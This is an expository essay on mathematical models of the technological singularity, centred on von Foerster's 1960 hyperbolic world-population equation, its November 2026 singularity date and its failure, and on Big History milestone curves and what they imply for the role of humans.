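# The role of humans in models of the technological singularity and posthuman futures

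## What a singularity is, and what to ask of a model about its people

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier models of human affairs stop applying. Many of the people who write about it expect it this century. Some fit a curve to world population, economic output or a list of historical milestones, and find that it goes to infinity at a definite date. Others use a theory of evolution in which humanity is a stage between two kinds of organisation, much as single cells were a stage between molecules and animals. The role of humans varies widely between these theories. In some, people cause the acceleration. In others, they are a quantity plotted on a graph or the raw material for something larger, and their role can be hard to identify.

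### Four meanings of one word

The idea of a technological singularity predates the term. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

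The term "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and the way people live were changing ever faster. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam did not date the conversation, and his account of it does not give a mechanism for the singularity or mention thinking machines.

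Both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, over and over. It is hard to say whether Ulam meant "essential" in this technical sense. If he did, the phrase describes wild behaviour more than endless growth. A page later Ulam compares von Neumann's political forecasts to analytic continuation, a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. A function cannot be extended that way through a singularity. So the oldest sense of the word in this debate is a limit on predicting the future from the past.

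The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the word in 1983 and gave it a cause. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, and that at this point "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge listed four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, interfaces so close that the person using them counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. People are an ingredient in three of the four. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, and that ordinary progress would not be enough. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. (Vinge's further claim, that nobody can know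 what lies beyond the singularity, is an argument and needs its own assessment.)

Many readers now take "singularity" to mean runaway machine intelligence, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Humans play a large part in this account until they build that machine, and then their part abruptly ends. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", and his abstract opens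 with the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

Two further meanings come from mathematics and physics, and neither requires people or technology. In mathematics, an equation has a finite-time singularity if its solution becomes infinite at a definite time. Physicists use "singularity" more loosely for the point at which a theory's equations give infinite or meaningless results and so can no longer describe the world.

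The meanings of "singularity" are easy to confuse. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity), and the one he considers core, Good's intelligence explosion, with or without any infinity. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings and says that few if any people find literally infinite progress plausible. He also complains that the word has led critics to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and therefore to dismiss it as unphysical.

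The meanings can conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099 contradicts both Vinge and Good. Vinge held that the period after superhuman intelligence is unpredictable, and in Good's intelligence explosion, progress would outpace the old trend. According to AISafety.info, a site that introduces readers to AI risk, AI alignment researchers have largely stopped using the term, which people had used inconsistently.

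Evidence for a singularity in one sense of the word is not necessarily evidence for a singularity in another. We can't infer from a population curve that goes to infinity in 2050 whether machines will outthink people that year. Good's intelligence explosion could happen, and level off at some physical limit, without any quantity becoming infinite.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Most of the mathematical theories depend on a distinction between two kinds of fast growth. Suppose a quantity doubles in 100 years. If it grows exponentially, every later doubling also takes 100 years. If instead each doubling takes half as long as the last, the next ones take 50 years, 25, 12.5 and so on, and infinitely many doublings take only 200 years in total.

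| Years elapsed | Size if every doubling takes 100 years | Size if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 175 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 187.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 200 | 4 | no finite value |

Counting doublings does not distinguish the two during the first century, but near the end they differ greatly. After twenty doublings, the quantity in the right-hand column is about a million times its starting size, and all its later doublings must fit into the remaining hour and forty minutes.

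The exponential case is the solution of

dx/dt = kx

where x is the quantity, t is time and k is a constant. Growth per year is a fixed percentage of what is already there. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), with x₀ the starting size, and it is finite at every date, however remote. An exponential has no singularity anywhere.

The second case is the solution of

dx/dt = kx²

and the extra factor of x changes everything. The percentage growth rate is now kx, so it rises as the quantity rises. To solve the equation, look at the reciprocal, 1/x. It falls at the constant rate k, in a straight line, and a straight line that slopes down reaches zero at a definite time. When 1/x reaches zero, x is infinite. Written out, x = C/(t* − t), where C is 1/k and t*, the singularity date, falls 1/(kx₀) after the start. This is hyperbolic growth. In the example x₀ is 1, k is 0.005 per year and t* is year 200. The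 quantity grows at 0.5 per cent a year at the start, 1 per cent in year 100 and 10 per cent in year 190.

Any exponent greater than 1, not only 2, produces an infinity at a finite date. Johansen and Sornette (2001) show this in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, using the general form dp/dt = rp^(1+δ), where p is population, r is a constant and δ is positive. If δ is zero, growth is exponential. Their population figures show why someone might apply such an equation to humans, since later doublings took less time. World population took more than 1,600 years to grow from 300 million to 600 million, 123 years to grow from one billion to two, and 47 years to grow from two to four.

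Chalmers quotes a thought experiment from Yudkowsky that shows where an extra factor of x might come from. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of design work. While humans do the designing, each doubling takes two years, and growth is exponential. Once machines as capable as humans take over, each doubling of their speed halves the time needed for the next: two years, one year, six months, three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that physical law prevents it from continuing indefinitely.

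People who announce the singularity sometimes ignore the distinction. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, but also described the transition as part of a single exponential. An exponential has no special moment, so the mathematics cannot justify singling out 2026, though Altman may be right that something enormous is under way.

### What an infinity in an equation shows

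Nothing measured on Earth has ever become infinite, so when an equation gives an infinite value for a population, the sensible conclusion is that the equation stops applying before that date. A 1960 equation for world population gave an infinite value for November 2026, but the population was still finite at the end of that month.

In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Hut (2017) recalls the first model of the atom with a nucleus, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. A short calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, at which point the distance would be zero and the force infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms were singularities, and over some decades they replaced it with quantum theory, in which the infinity does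 not occur. Hut regards the singularity at the centre of a black hole in the same way, as shorthand for an inner core that present theory cannot describe. He thinks talk of a technological singularity rests on a misunderstanding of this usage.

The infinity is partly an artefact of writing the model as a differential equation, which treats growth as continuous and so allows a doubling to take a billionth of a second. Real populations grow by births, and real economies by investments that take time to pay off. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution (2024)* notes that the same models have no singularity when written in discrete steps, which are usually closer to how the real systems behave. In the worked example, adding kx² once a year makes the quantity about fifty times its starting size in year 200. It then grows enormously, but it is finite in every later year.

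Hyperbolic curves can still be useful. Sandberg discusses economists who reject any growth equation that yields infinite knowledge in finite time, which leaves exponential growth as the only admissible kind. He objects that this asks too much, because a simple model can fit the past and the near future well and still fail later, when some factor it leaves out begins to matter. That seems right, and it suggests that if growth really has been hyperbolic, t* is only a date before which the pattern must break. In practice the date is imprecise, because small errors in the data move it a long way. Johansen and Sornette got 2078 from a simple fit to world population, and settled on 2052, give or take ten years, after more elaborate ones.

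The infinity in these models is equally compatible with a later collapse, a gentle levelling-off and a world run by machines. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime, as when water freezes. Some authors surveyed in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* infer only that the growth is unsustainable. Others, particularly in Big History (the study of the cosmos, life and humanity as one continuous history), expect a profound shift in technology and evolution. Choosing among these outcomes requires knowing what was driving the growth, and in most of these models people are among the possible drivers.

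### Three questions about people

Three questions help to locate the human beings in a theory of this kind:

1. Do humans appear in the model, and if so, as what?
2. Would the result change if one removed them?
3. What follows from the model about humans after the singularity date?

A model can treat humans as a population count, as workers whose labour goes into output, or as sources of ideas, on the reasoning that a larger population contains more people able to improve technology. It can also treat them as components of a larger system, as cells are components of an animal. Humans can also shape a model's result from outside it, by choosing the data. *2006 (2007)*, an essay on the history of AI, lists major events that seem to converge on a date around 2040, then raises the possibility that the convergence comes from human memory, which may give equal space to longer and longer stretches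 of time the further back it goes.

There are two ways to remove people from a model. One can delete the quantity that represents them, or keep it and let it stand for something else. Take dx/dt = kx², where x is the number of humans. Deleting x leaves no equation, but x could stand for bacteria or processors without changing the mathematics, so the model doesn't depend on anything specifically human. In the speed explosion, by contrast, human designers limit growth to an exponential, and replacing them with machines creates the singularity.

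One year after t*, the formula in the worked example gives a value of minus 200. A population cannot be negative, so anything an author says about life after t* must come from a source other than the hyperbola.

The word "singularity" often appears with "posthuman", which means a being or civilisation that descends from humans, or that humans made, and that no longer counts as human. This definition doesn't specify what happens to existing people. Vinge, who expected a "Post-Human era", thought humans might become physically extinct, or that their nearest equivalents might survive as specialised parts of larger minds. The best outcome he could ask for was that "humans themselves would become their own successors". Fisher and Severini report that, for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, posthumanity depends on present technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Both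 conditions could hold in any of the futures Vinge described.

Evolutionary theories describe a singularity in terms of levels. An evolutionary level is a kind of organisation whose units consist of, or come from, units of an earlier kind, as cells consist of molecules. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity (2025)* describes both biological and technological evolution as a process that reuses existing core processes to produce new capabilities at higher levels. In the biological cases that Sandberg cites, such as the origin of many-celled organisms, the smaller systems merge without losing their differences and often come to depend on the whole. For people, it matters greatly whether the new units consist of them or only come from them. A cell remains a working part of an animal, whereas an engineer is not part of the machine they build, which can keep running after they die.

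## Humans as a head count: the population equation that pointed to November 2026

The simplest way to put humans into a model of accelerating change is to count them. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, did this in a 1960 paper in *Science*, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The title gives the date on which world population became infinite in their equation.

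### One player against nature

They started with an imaginary population in near-paradise, with unlimited food and no dangers, whose members all behave identically. If N is the number of members, and a is the birth rate minus the death rate, then

dN/dt = aN

and growth is exponential as long as a stays constant. Real environments are harsher, so biologists usually let a fall as N rises. In a crowded population there is less food for each animal, and predators find prey more easily. The simplest version, a = a₀ − a₁N, gives the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off when N reaches a₀/a₁. It describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

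Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that communication could reverse this effect. They argued from game theory, the mathematical study of conflict and cooperation. Animals that communicate poorly have to compete in a many-player game where one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss, but animals that communicate well can form coalitions. If the coalitions keep merging until everyone belongs to one, the whole population acts as a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is more versatile, so it can reduce environmental dangers and improve living conditions. On this view, each additional person makes life easier for the rest, and a rises with N. Von Foerster's group cited the growth of cities and mass communication as signs that humans were such a population.

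They then "tentatively" gave the idea the form a = a₀N^(1/m), where a₀ and m are constants whose values they would take from the data. The equation becomes

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/m)

The exponent is greater than 1 for any positive m, so N becomes infinite at a finite date t*. The solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^m

with K = (m/a₀)^m. When m is exactly 1, this is the hyperbola C/(t* − t). On the date t*, they wrote, "the clever population annihilates itself".

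The argument about coalitions gives a reason for a to rise with N, but not for it to rise as a power of N. If a rose with the logarithm of N instead, people would still cooperate and growth would still be faster than exponential, but N would be finite at every date. So the infinity comes from the formula the authors tried, and cooperation alone does not imply it. A good fit also cannot show that cooperation caused the growth, because other assumptions about people lead to the same curve. The economist Michael Kremer later explained it by the number of inventors in a population, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* derives it from the number of possible pairs.

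### Fitting the curve

The authors searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, a span of about 100 generations. They used world totals so that migration and local disasters would largely cancel out. They also dropped any estimate that seemed to be a copy of another, since it would have counted twice. The best-fitting curve had these constants:

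t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 (calendar year)

K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹

m = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. Because m is so close to 1, the curve is nearly a pure hyperbola. The yearly growth rate is therefore roughly one divided by the number of years left before November 2026, which comes to 1.5 per cent in 1960, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The population's doubling time is about half the time left. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the curve implied a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

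A point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. Cohen pointed out that von Foerster's paper gives the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the singularity could fall anywhere between May 2021 and May 2032.

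"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" includes two tests of its formula, one serious and one for fun. The serious test estimates how well someone in the past could have predicted t* from the population evidence of the time. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper adds that, in 1960, reaching doomsday meant extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. That is true of calendar time but misleading for a hyperbola, because the formula has the population doubling infinitely many times in that last 4 per cent, compared with about five times in the two thousand years before it.

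For fun, they ran the curve backwards. It gave about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a single "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They said the curve failed there because the assumption that people communicate with one another loses its meaning so far back.

*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that critics also objected to the "exotic" prediction, the lack of a supporting model and the formula's suspicious simplicity. As more population data appeared, they found that the exponent m varied between about 0.7 and 1. The article defends the curve as the best description of the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution.

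### Where the population left the curve

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* quotes the 1960 result in rounded form, with an exponent of 1, a singularity in 2026 and a constant equivalent to about 215 billion person-years (people multiplied by years). For 1958, 68 years before 2026, this gives 215/68, or 3.2 billion people. The table compares the rounded curve, the curve with its original constants and the real population, all in billions.

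| Year | Rounded curve, 215/(2026 − t) | Curve with the 1960 constants | Real population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2000 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 35.8 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Both curves are roughly right for 1958, but for 2020 the original is more than three times too high and the rounded version more than four times. Even if we move the singularity to 2032, the latest date the stated margin of error allows, and keep the other constants, the curve gives about 15 billion people for 2020, which is still much too high.

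Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* puts the divergence in the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was ahead of schedule. These accounts are easier to reconcile because the population overtook the original curve before it fell behind. The 1960 constants give 3.3 billion people for 1970, when about 3.7 billion were alive. Around 1994 the two figures nearly matched, at about 5.6 billion, but only because two curves with very different slopes were crossing.

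The growth rate shows the failure much earlier. In the formula the rate can only rise, but *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* reports that it peaked at about 2.1 per cent in 1962 and then fell steadily. The pattern that von Foerster and his colleagues had found in two thousand years of data therefore ended about two years after they published it.

The cause was the demographic transition, in which death rates fall before birth rates do. Better medicine, sanitation and food production lower death rates, and the population grows very fast until families become smaller. Much of the world was in that fast-growing phase in 1960. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, and that yearly births have dropped from 32 to 16 per thousand people. The population took 48 years to grow from two billion to four, and another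 48 to grow from four to eight. This constant doubling time means that growth had slowed to an exponential rate, and Hart adds that the rate of increase is now falling every year.

People kept cooperating, and food production and medicine continued to improve, much as the coalition argument would lead one to expect. But better living conditions stopped leading to faster population growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues had treated *a* as a rough measure of the standard of living, which was a reasonable guess for most of history, because better-fed people lost fewer children. Today some of the lowest birth rates are in rich countries. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, mentions South Korea, Japan and much of Western Europe as places where demographers now worry about too few births.

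### Kapitza's characteristic time

The Russian physicist Sergey Kapitza tried to keep the hyperbola but correct its results for the distant past and the near future. In 1996 he proposed treating humanity as a single system whose parts interact through trade, migration and the exchange of information. He argued that with so many people and influences, local differences would average out and the total population would follow a simple law. The plain hyperbola could not be that law, he noted, because it implied that ten people were alive 20 billion years ago and that the population would double in less than a year in 2024. He thought the equation needed only to account for the length of a human life.

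If N = C/(t* − t), the number of people added per year is C/(t* − t)². Kapitza added the square of a characteristic time, τ, to the denominator:

dN/dt = C/((t* − t)² + τ²)

Long before t*, the τ² term is too small to matter, and growth is hyperbolic. Near t* it takes over, because the denominator can never be smaller than τ², and so yearly growth can never exceed C/τ². The solution is

N = (C/τ) arccot((t* − t)/τ)

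The arccotangent (the angle with a given cotangent) rises from 0 in the distant past to π/2 at t* and then towards π in the distant future. The population therefore approaches a finite limit of πC/τ.

Kapitza's preferred fit has C = 186 billion person-years, t* = 2007 and τ = 42 years. These constants give a population of about 7 billion in 2007, growing by about 105 million a year towards a limit of about 14 billion. The singularity date now marks the middle of the demographic transition, when the yearly increase is greatest. For the remote past, Kapitza added a term of 1/τ to the original quadratic equation, so the population grows by at least one person every 42 years. With the same constants, that equation starts from zero about 4.4 million years ago and no longer implies the solitary Adam.

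Kapitza described τ as the interval that characterises human reproductive capacity and lifespan. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* interprets it as the span of a generation, about 45 years. A biological limit on growth is plausible, since even people who cooperate well need years to raise a new generation. But Kapitza got his value of 42 years by fitting the formula to population data, not by measuring lifespans or ages at parenthood, and he acknowledged that it depends mainly on recent data from the transition itself. He therefore chose a formula that allowed growth to slow and used the observed slowdown to set the timing, rather than deriving the slowdown from human biology.

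Kapitza's fit is far better than the hyperbola. It gives 8.3 billion people for 2020, about half a billion too many. It is less accurate on the timing of the transition, because its percentage growth rate peaks at 1.7 per cent in 1989, whereas the real peak was higher and came 27 years earlier.

The number of people also plays a smaller role in this equation. In the 1960 version, growth depends on the population size, N, whereas in Kapitza's final stage it depends only on the date. Rewriting the equation in terms of N shows that growth speeds up until the population reaches half its limit and then slows down, but the equation doesn't explain why the turning point should come at the seven-billionth person. In a later text, Kapitza rejects the view that scarce resources set the limit and says that the growth and spread of knowledge determine human development. That may be so, but the model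 contains no quantity that represents knowledge.

A different repair leads to a different future. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population record up to 2023 and found that one hyperbola does not cover all of history. It works from about 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030. Growth before 1700 followed a slower curve, and Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. To avoid the infinity, he also added the square of a characteristic time, but he applied it to the population itself instead of its yearly growth:

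N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²)

With C at 263 billion person-years and τ at 32 years, the population in Yakovenko's formula peaks at about 8.2 billion in 2030 and then declines as steeply as it rose. In Kapitza's formula, it levels off at 14 billion. The two formulas are almost the same until shortly before t*, so the long record of hyperbolic growth can't be used to choose between them. Yakovenko's peak already looks too low, because DeGeurin puts the population at around 8.3 billion in October 2026. However, that is a United Nations figure, and Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower.

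### The date arrives

By November 2026 everyone who wrote about the forecast agreed that it had failed to describe world population, but they disagreed about whether von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had meant it as a forecast.

Javier Birchenall published a reflection in *Science* that autumn, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the original paper with him, replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha credits Birchenall with recovering a forgotten innovation in modelling, along with its early successes and eventual failure, but says he overlooked the joke. Von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. In Rocha's view, he expected social, biological or ecological limits to produce a "people-stat" that would hold the population in check, as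 a thermostat holds a temperature. The larger lesson was that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt.

The 1960 paper supports much of this. Its title is conditional on the population growing as before, and its last part is about how to prevent that. The authors called a deliberate control on births a "peoplo-stat". They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to establish. Holding the population steady would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal. They also mentioned emigration into space, but regretted that nobody could give the emigrants a permit to return.

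Rocha is right that von Foerster and his co-authors were not predicting a catastrophe, but it goes too far to say that they expected limits to arise by themselves. They wrote that people need not wait for an external mechanism and could take control. This is closer to what Rocha himself recalls from his conversations with von Foerster, that the paper was partly a way of urging humanity to act before finite resources limited population growth.

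Some contemporary readers also missed the joke. In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to "cry extinction of the human race", and to do it with earnest equations. He and his co-authors had encouraged this reading by siding with the optimists who thought technology would always keep people fed, then adding that their generation's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. MacEachern told Gibbs that he doubts they believed humanity would end on that day, and that the theatrical presentation is why people still remember the mathematics.

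In the same article, Cohen made a more substantial objection than his point about the birthday, saying that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is correct about the equation but unfair to the paper, which discusses smaller families at length. The birth rate has halved, as the authors said it must, but the population is still growing because death rates also fell and the large generations born earlier have had children of their own. No one built a worldwide control mechanism with a target. Some governments tried to influence family size, but much of the change came from couples deciding for themselves.

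### Interchangeable people

In the 1960 equation, humans are the quantity that grows and, through their cooperation, the reason it grows faster and faster. Their role is smaller in the logistic curve, where each additional person only adds to the demand for resources.

The equation does not distinguish between individuals. A newborn and a doctor each add one to N, and each raises the growth rate by the same tiny amount. A thousand people in one town count the same as a thousand hermits, even though the argument depends on people communicating. The authors proposed the hypothesis for any population whose members can communicate, and chose humans because human history offered the best long records.

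The equation's most serious omission is people's choice of how many children to have. Its growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and the model makes both depend only on population size. It therefore cannot represent a couple's decision to stop at two children, whether their reason is schooling, the cost of housing or confidence that both children will survive. This omission made little difference to the total while most couples had large families, but the equation had no variable to account for the change when they began to choose smaller ones.

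Demographers usually project population by dividing the world into regions, making assumptions about how birth and death rates will change in each, and adding up the results for the next generation or two. These projections are less elegant than a hyperbola and depend on guesses about what future parents will want, but they don't produce a singularity. Hart reports that the best current estimates have the population peaking at 10.3 billion towards the end of this century and probably falling after that.

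## Humans as events on a timeline: the milestone curves of Big History

Several Big Historians measure how quickly the great events of the past follow one another, rather than counting people. They use a milestone series, a dated list of major events that typically starts with the first stars or the first life and ends near the present. In the early 2000s, a physicist in Geneva and a physicist in Moscow independently drew up such lists. The curves that best fit the two lists become infinite in 2029 and 2027, respectively. Humans appear as entries on these curves, after flowering plants and the first mammals.

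### From a list to a curve

Theodore Modis compiled the Geneva list by distilling thirteen accounts of cosmic and human history into 28 "canonical" milestones. Most are clusters of events, such as one that combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 27 of the milestones, leaving out the Big Bang, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next, and these intervals shorten steeply towards the present.

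In Moscow, Alexander Panov listed 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He then divided one by the number of years between neighbouring events to get the macrodevelopment rate, the number of milestones per year. For example, Modis dates the Industrial Revolution to about 1775 and the cluster with the car and the aeroplane to about 1900, so the gap is 125 years and the rate is 0.008 milestones a year. Repeating this for every pair of neighbouring events gives a series of rates to plot against the dates.

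Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied Panov's method to both lists and searched for the singularity date that gave the best fit. If t is the calendar year, the rates are approximately

Modis–Kurzweil list: 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov's list: 1.886/(2027 − t)

Each formula accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the variation in its list. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, the physicists Alessandro Bellina, Giordano De Marzo and Vittorio Loreto quote both formulas and try to explain them. The table compares some of the gaps in the Modis–Kurzweil list with those the first formula gives.

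| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Years to the next, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 490 million |
| First mammals and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Emergence of *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 270,000 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 |
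| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, radio, car, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| Structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown | 17 |

The wait after each milestone is the time left until 2029 divided by the constant 2.054, so each wait takes up nearly half of the remaining time.

This infinity is milder than the one in the population equation. The hyperbola describes the rate at which milestones occur, so their number grows only logarithmically. About fourteen more milestones after the Internet would bring the series to the last day before 2029. Bellina and colleagues criticize some earlier writers for treating the two patterns as one process because both formulas have the same shape.

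### A milestone every eighteen months

On the Modis–Kurzweil curve, the expected gap between milestones was about 63 years in 1900 and 14 years in 2000. In 2026 it is 1.5 years. If we start from the last entry, which Modis dates to 1995, the formula puts further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the second half of 2026. Each would have to be as important as agriculture, or as electricity, the car and the aeroplane combined.

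It is hard to name four such events. An exponential curve through Modis's milestones had predicted new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) concluded that none had appeared. The curve is exponential in the milestone's number; plotted against calendar years, it is a hyperbola, which is why the dates crowd together. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now counts AI as the latest milestone and considers it comparable in importance to the Internet, which brings the total to one of the four milestones the formula requires in thirty years.

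However, the count depends on how one groups events, and the lists include no rule for doing so. Someone could find several milestones in the 2020s alone by counting each large advance in AI separately, but would find only one by grouping them together, as Modis did with radio and aeroplanes.

Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the quiet period that follows. This definition can't be applied to recent events, because the length of that period is unknown until the next milestone arrives. He therefore could not assign a value to the Internet when he drew up the list. He also assumes that all the milestones are equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds a constant divided by the length of the quiet period. This is equivalent to the macrodevelopment rate.

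### What comes after the last entry

Kurzweil took the list as evidence that progress would keep accelerating. In his book he expects the singularity in 2045, a date that did not come from fitting the curve. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential, since Kurzweil's book shows a hyperbola going to infinity a few pages later.

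Korotayev thinks the singularity date marks an inflection point, around which acceleration gives way to deceleration, and that this change began some decades earlier. His main evidence is that world population followed a hyperbola with almost the same singularity date, then diverged from it. He puts the turning point for both population and world economic output at about 1973. This argument by analogy depends on the connection between population and the pace of events, which Korotayev explains only for the human events on the list.

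Modis also expects a slowdown, but he derives it from a different curve. He added up the complexity of successive milestones and fitted a logistic curve to the running total. The curve's midpoint, where growth is fastest, falls almost exactly on the last milestone in his list. The complexity added by each milestone therefore forms a bell shape with the present at the top, and the gaps between future milestones lengthen roughly as the gaps between past ones shortened. On this curve, the next milestones after 1995 fall in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515.

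Modis himself says the logistic and the exponential fit the data about equally well, except at the most recent point, where the exponential is too high. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise describes the same data as either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity. The choice between predicting an imminent slowdown and predicting imminent runaway change therefore rests largely on a single gap, the 45 years between the cluster of milestones around 1950 and the Internet.

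Modis supports his choice with an argument from physics. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the mixture starts out simple, with the cream on top, becomes complicated, and ends up simple again, uniformly brown. He suggests that the complexity of the universe must likewise rise and then fall. But the coffee is a closed system, and he acknowledges that the world his milestones describe is an open one. Even if complexity has to decline eventually, the argument does not show that the decline should start now.

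His forecasts have also changed. AI arrived at least eight years before the 2033 milestone, and the 2025 paper places the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. In his latest statement, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) still holds that novelty may soon begin to slow, and compares this with the slowing growth of world population.

In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) arrive at a later date for the singularity, 2106. They leave out biology and divide the past 40,000 years of technology into four eras: hunting and gathering, crafts and farming, trade and industry, and the present "scientific-cybernetic" era. Each era has six phases, and the start of each phase counts as a milestone. If they use only the phases that have already begun, the singularity falls in 2018. But the first phase takes up about 30 per cent of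 every era, and the other proportions are similarly stable, so they use the earlier eras to predict that new phases will begin in 2030, 2055, 2070 and 2080. When they add these to the data, the best fit becomes 3.32/(2106 − t).

The move from 2018 to 2106 thus comes entirely from points that have not happened yet. The phases that Grinin and colleagues have observed show a slowdown. The phase that began in 1929 lasted 26 years, and the next, from 1955, lasted 40. They expect technology to speed up again from the 2030s and to slow down permanently around the end of the century.

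They attribute both changes to the ageing of the world's population. Older people need more medicine, their savings can pay for its development, and a shortage of workers encourages the use of robots. Later, when old people make up a much larger share of the population, their greater conservatism should reduce demand for new things. This account describes people in more detail than the other milestone theories do, including their ages, needs and tastes, but the equation contains only dates.

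### Milestones as combinations

Korotayev's formulas describe a pattern but do not explain its cause. Bellina and colleagues derive the pattern from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible. The adjacent possible is everything one step away from what already exists. Where there are wheels and boxes, for instance, a cart is one step away.

Suppose that M elements exist. They can contribute to something new singly, in pairs, in threes and so on, up to all M at once. Three elements give seven possibilities (three single elements, three pairs and one triple), ten elements give 1,023, and each further element roughly doubles the number. Most combinations come to nothing, and larger ones are harder to realise. The model therefore multiplies the number of combinations of size i by α^i, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The sum over all sizes is (1 + α)^M − 1. Ignoring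 the final 1, which is small once M is large, the number of new elements per year is

dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M

where ν sets the time scale. Each new element multiplies the rate by 1 + α.

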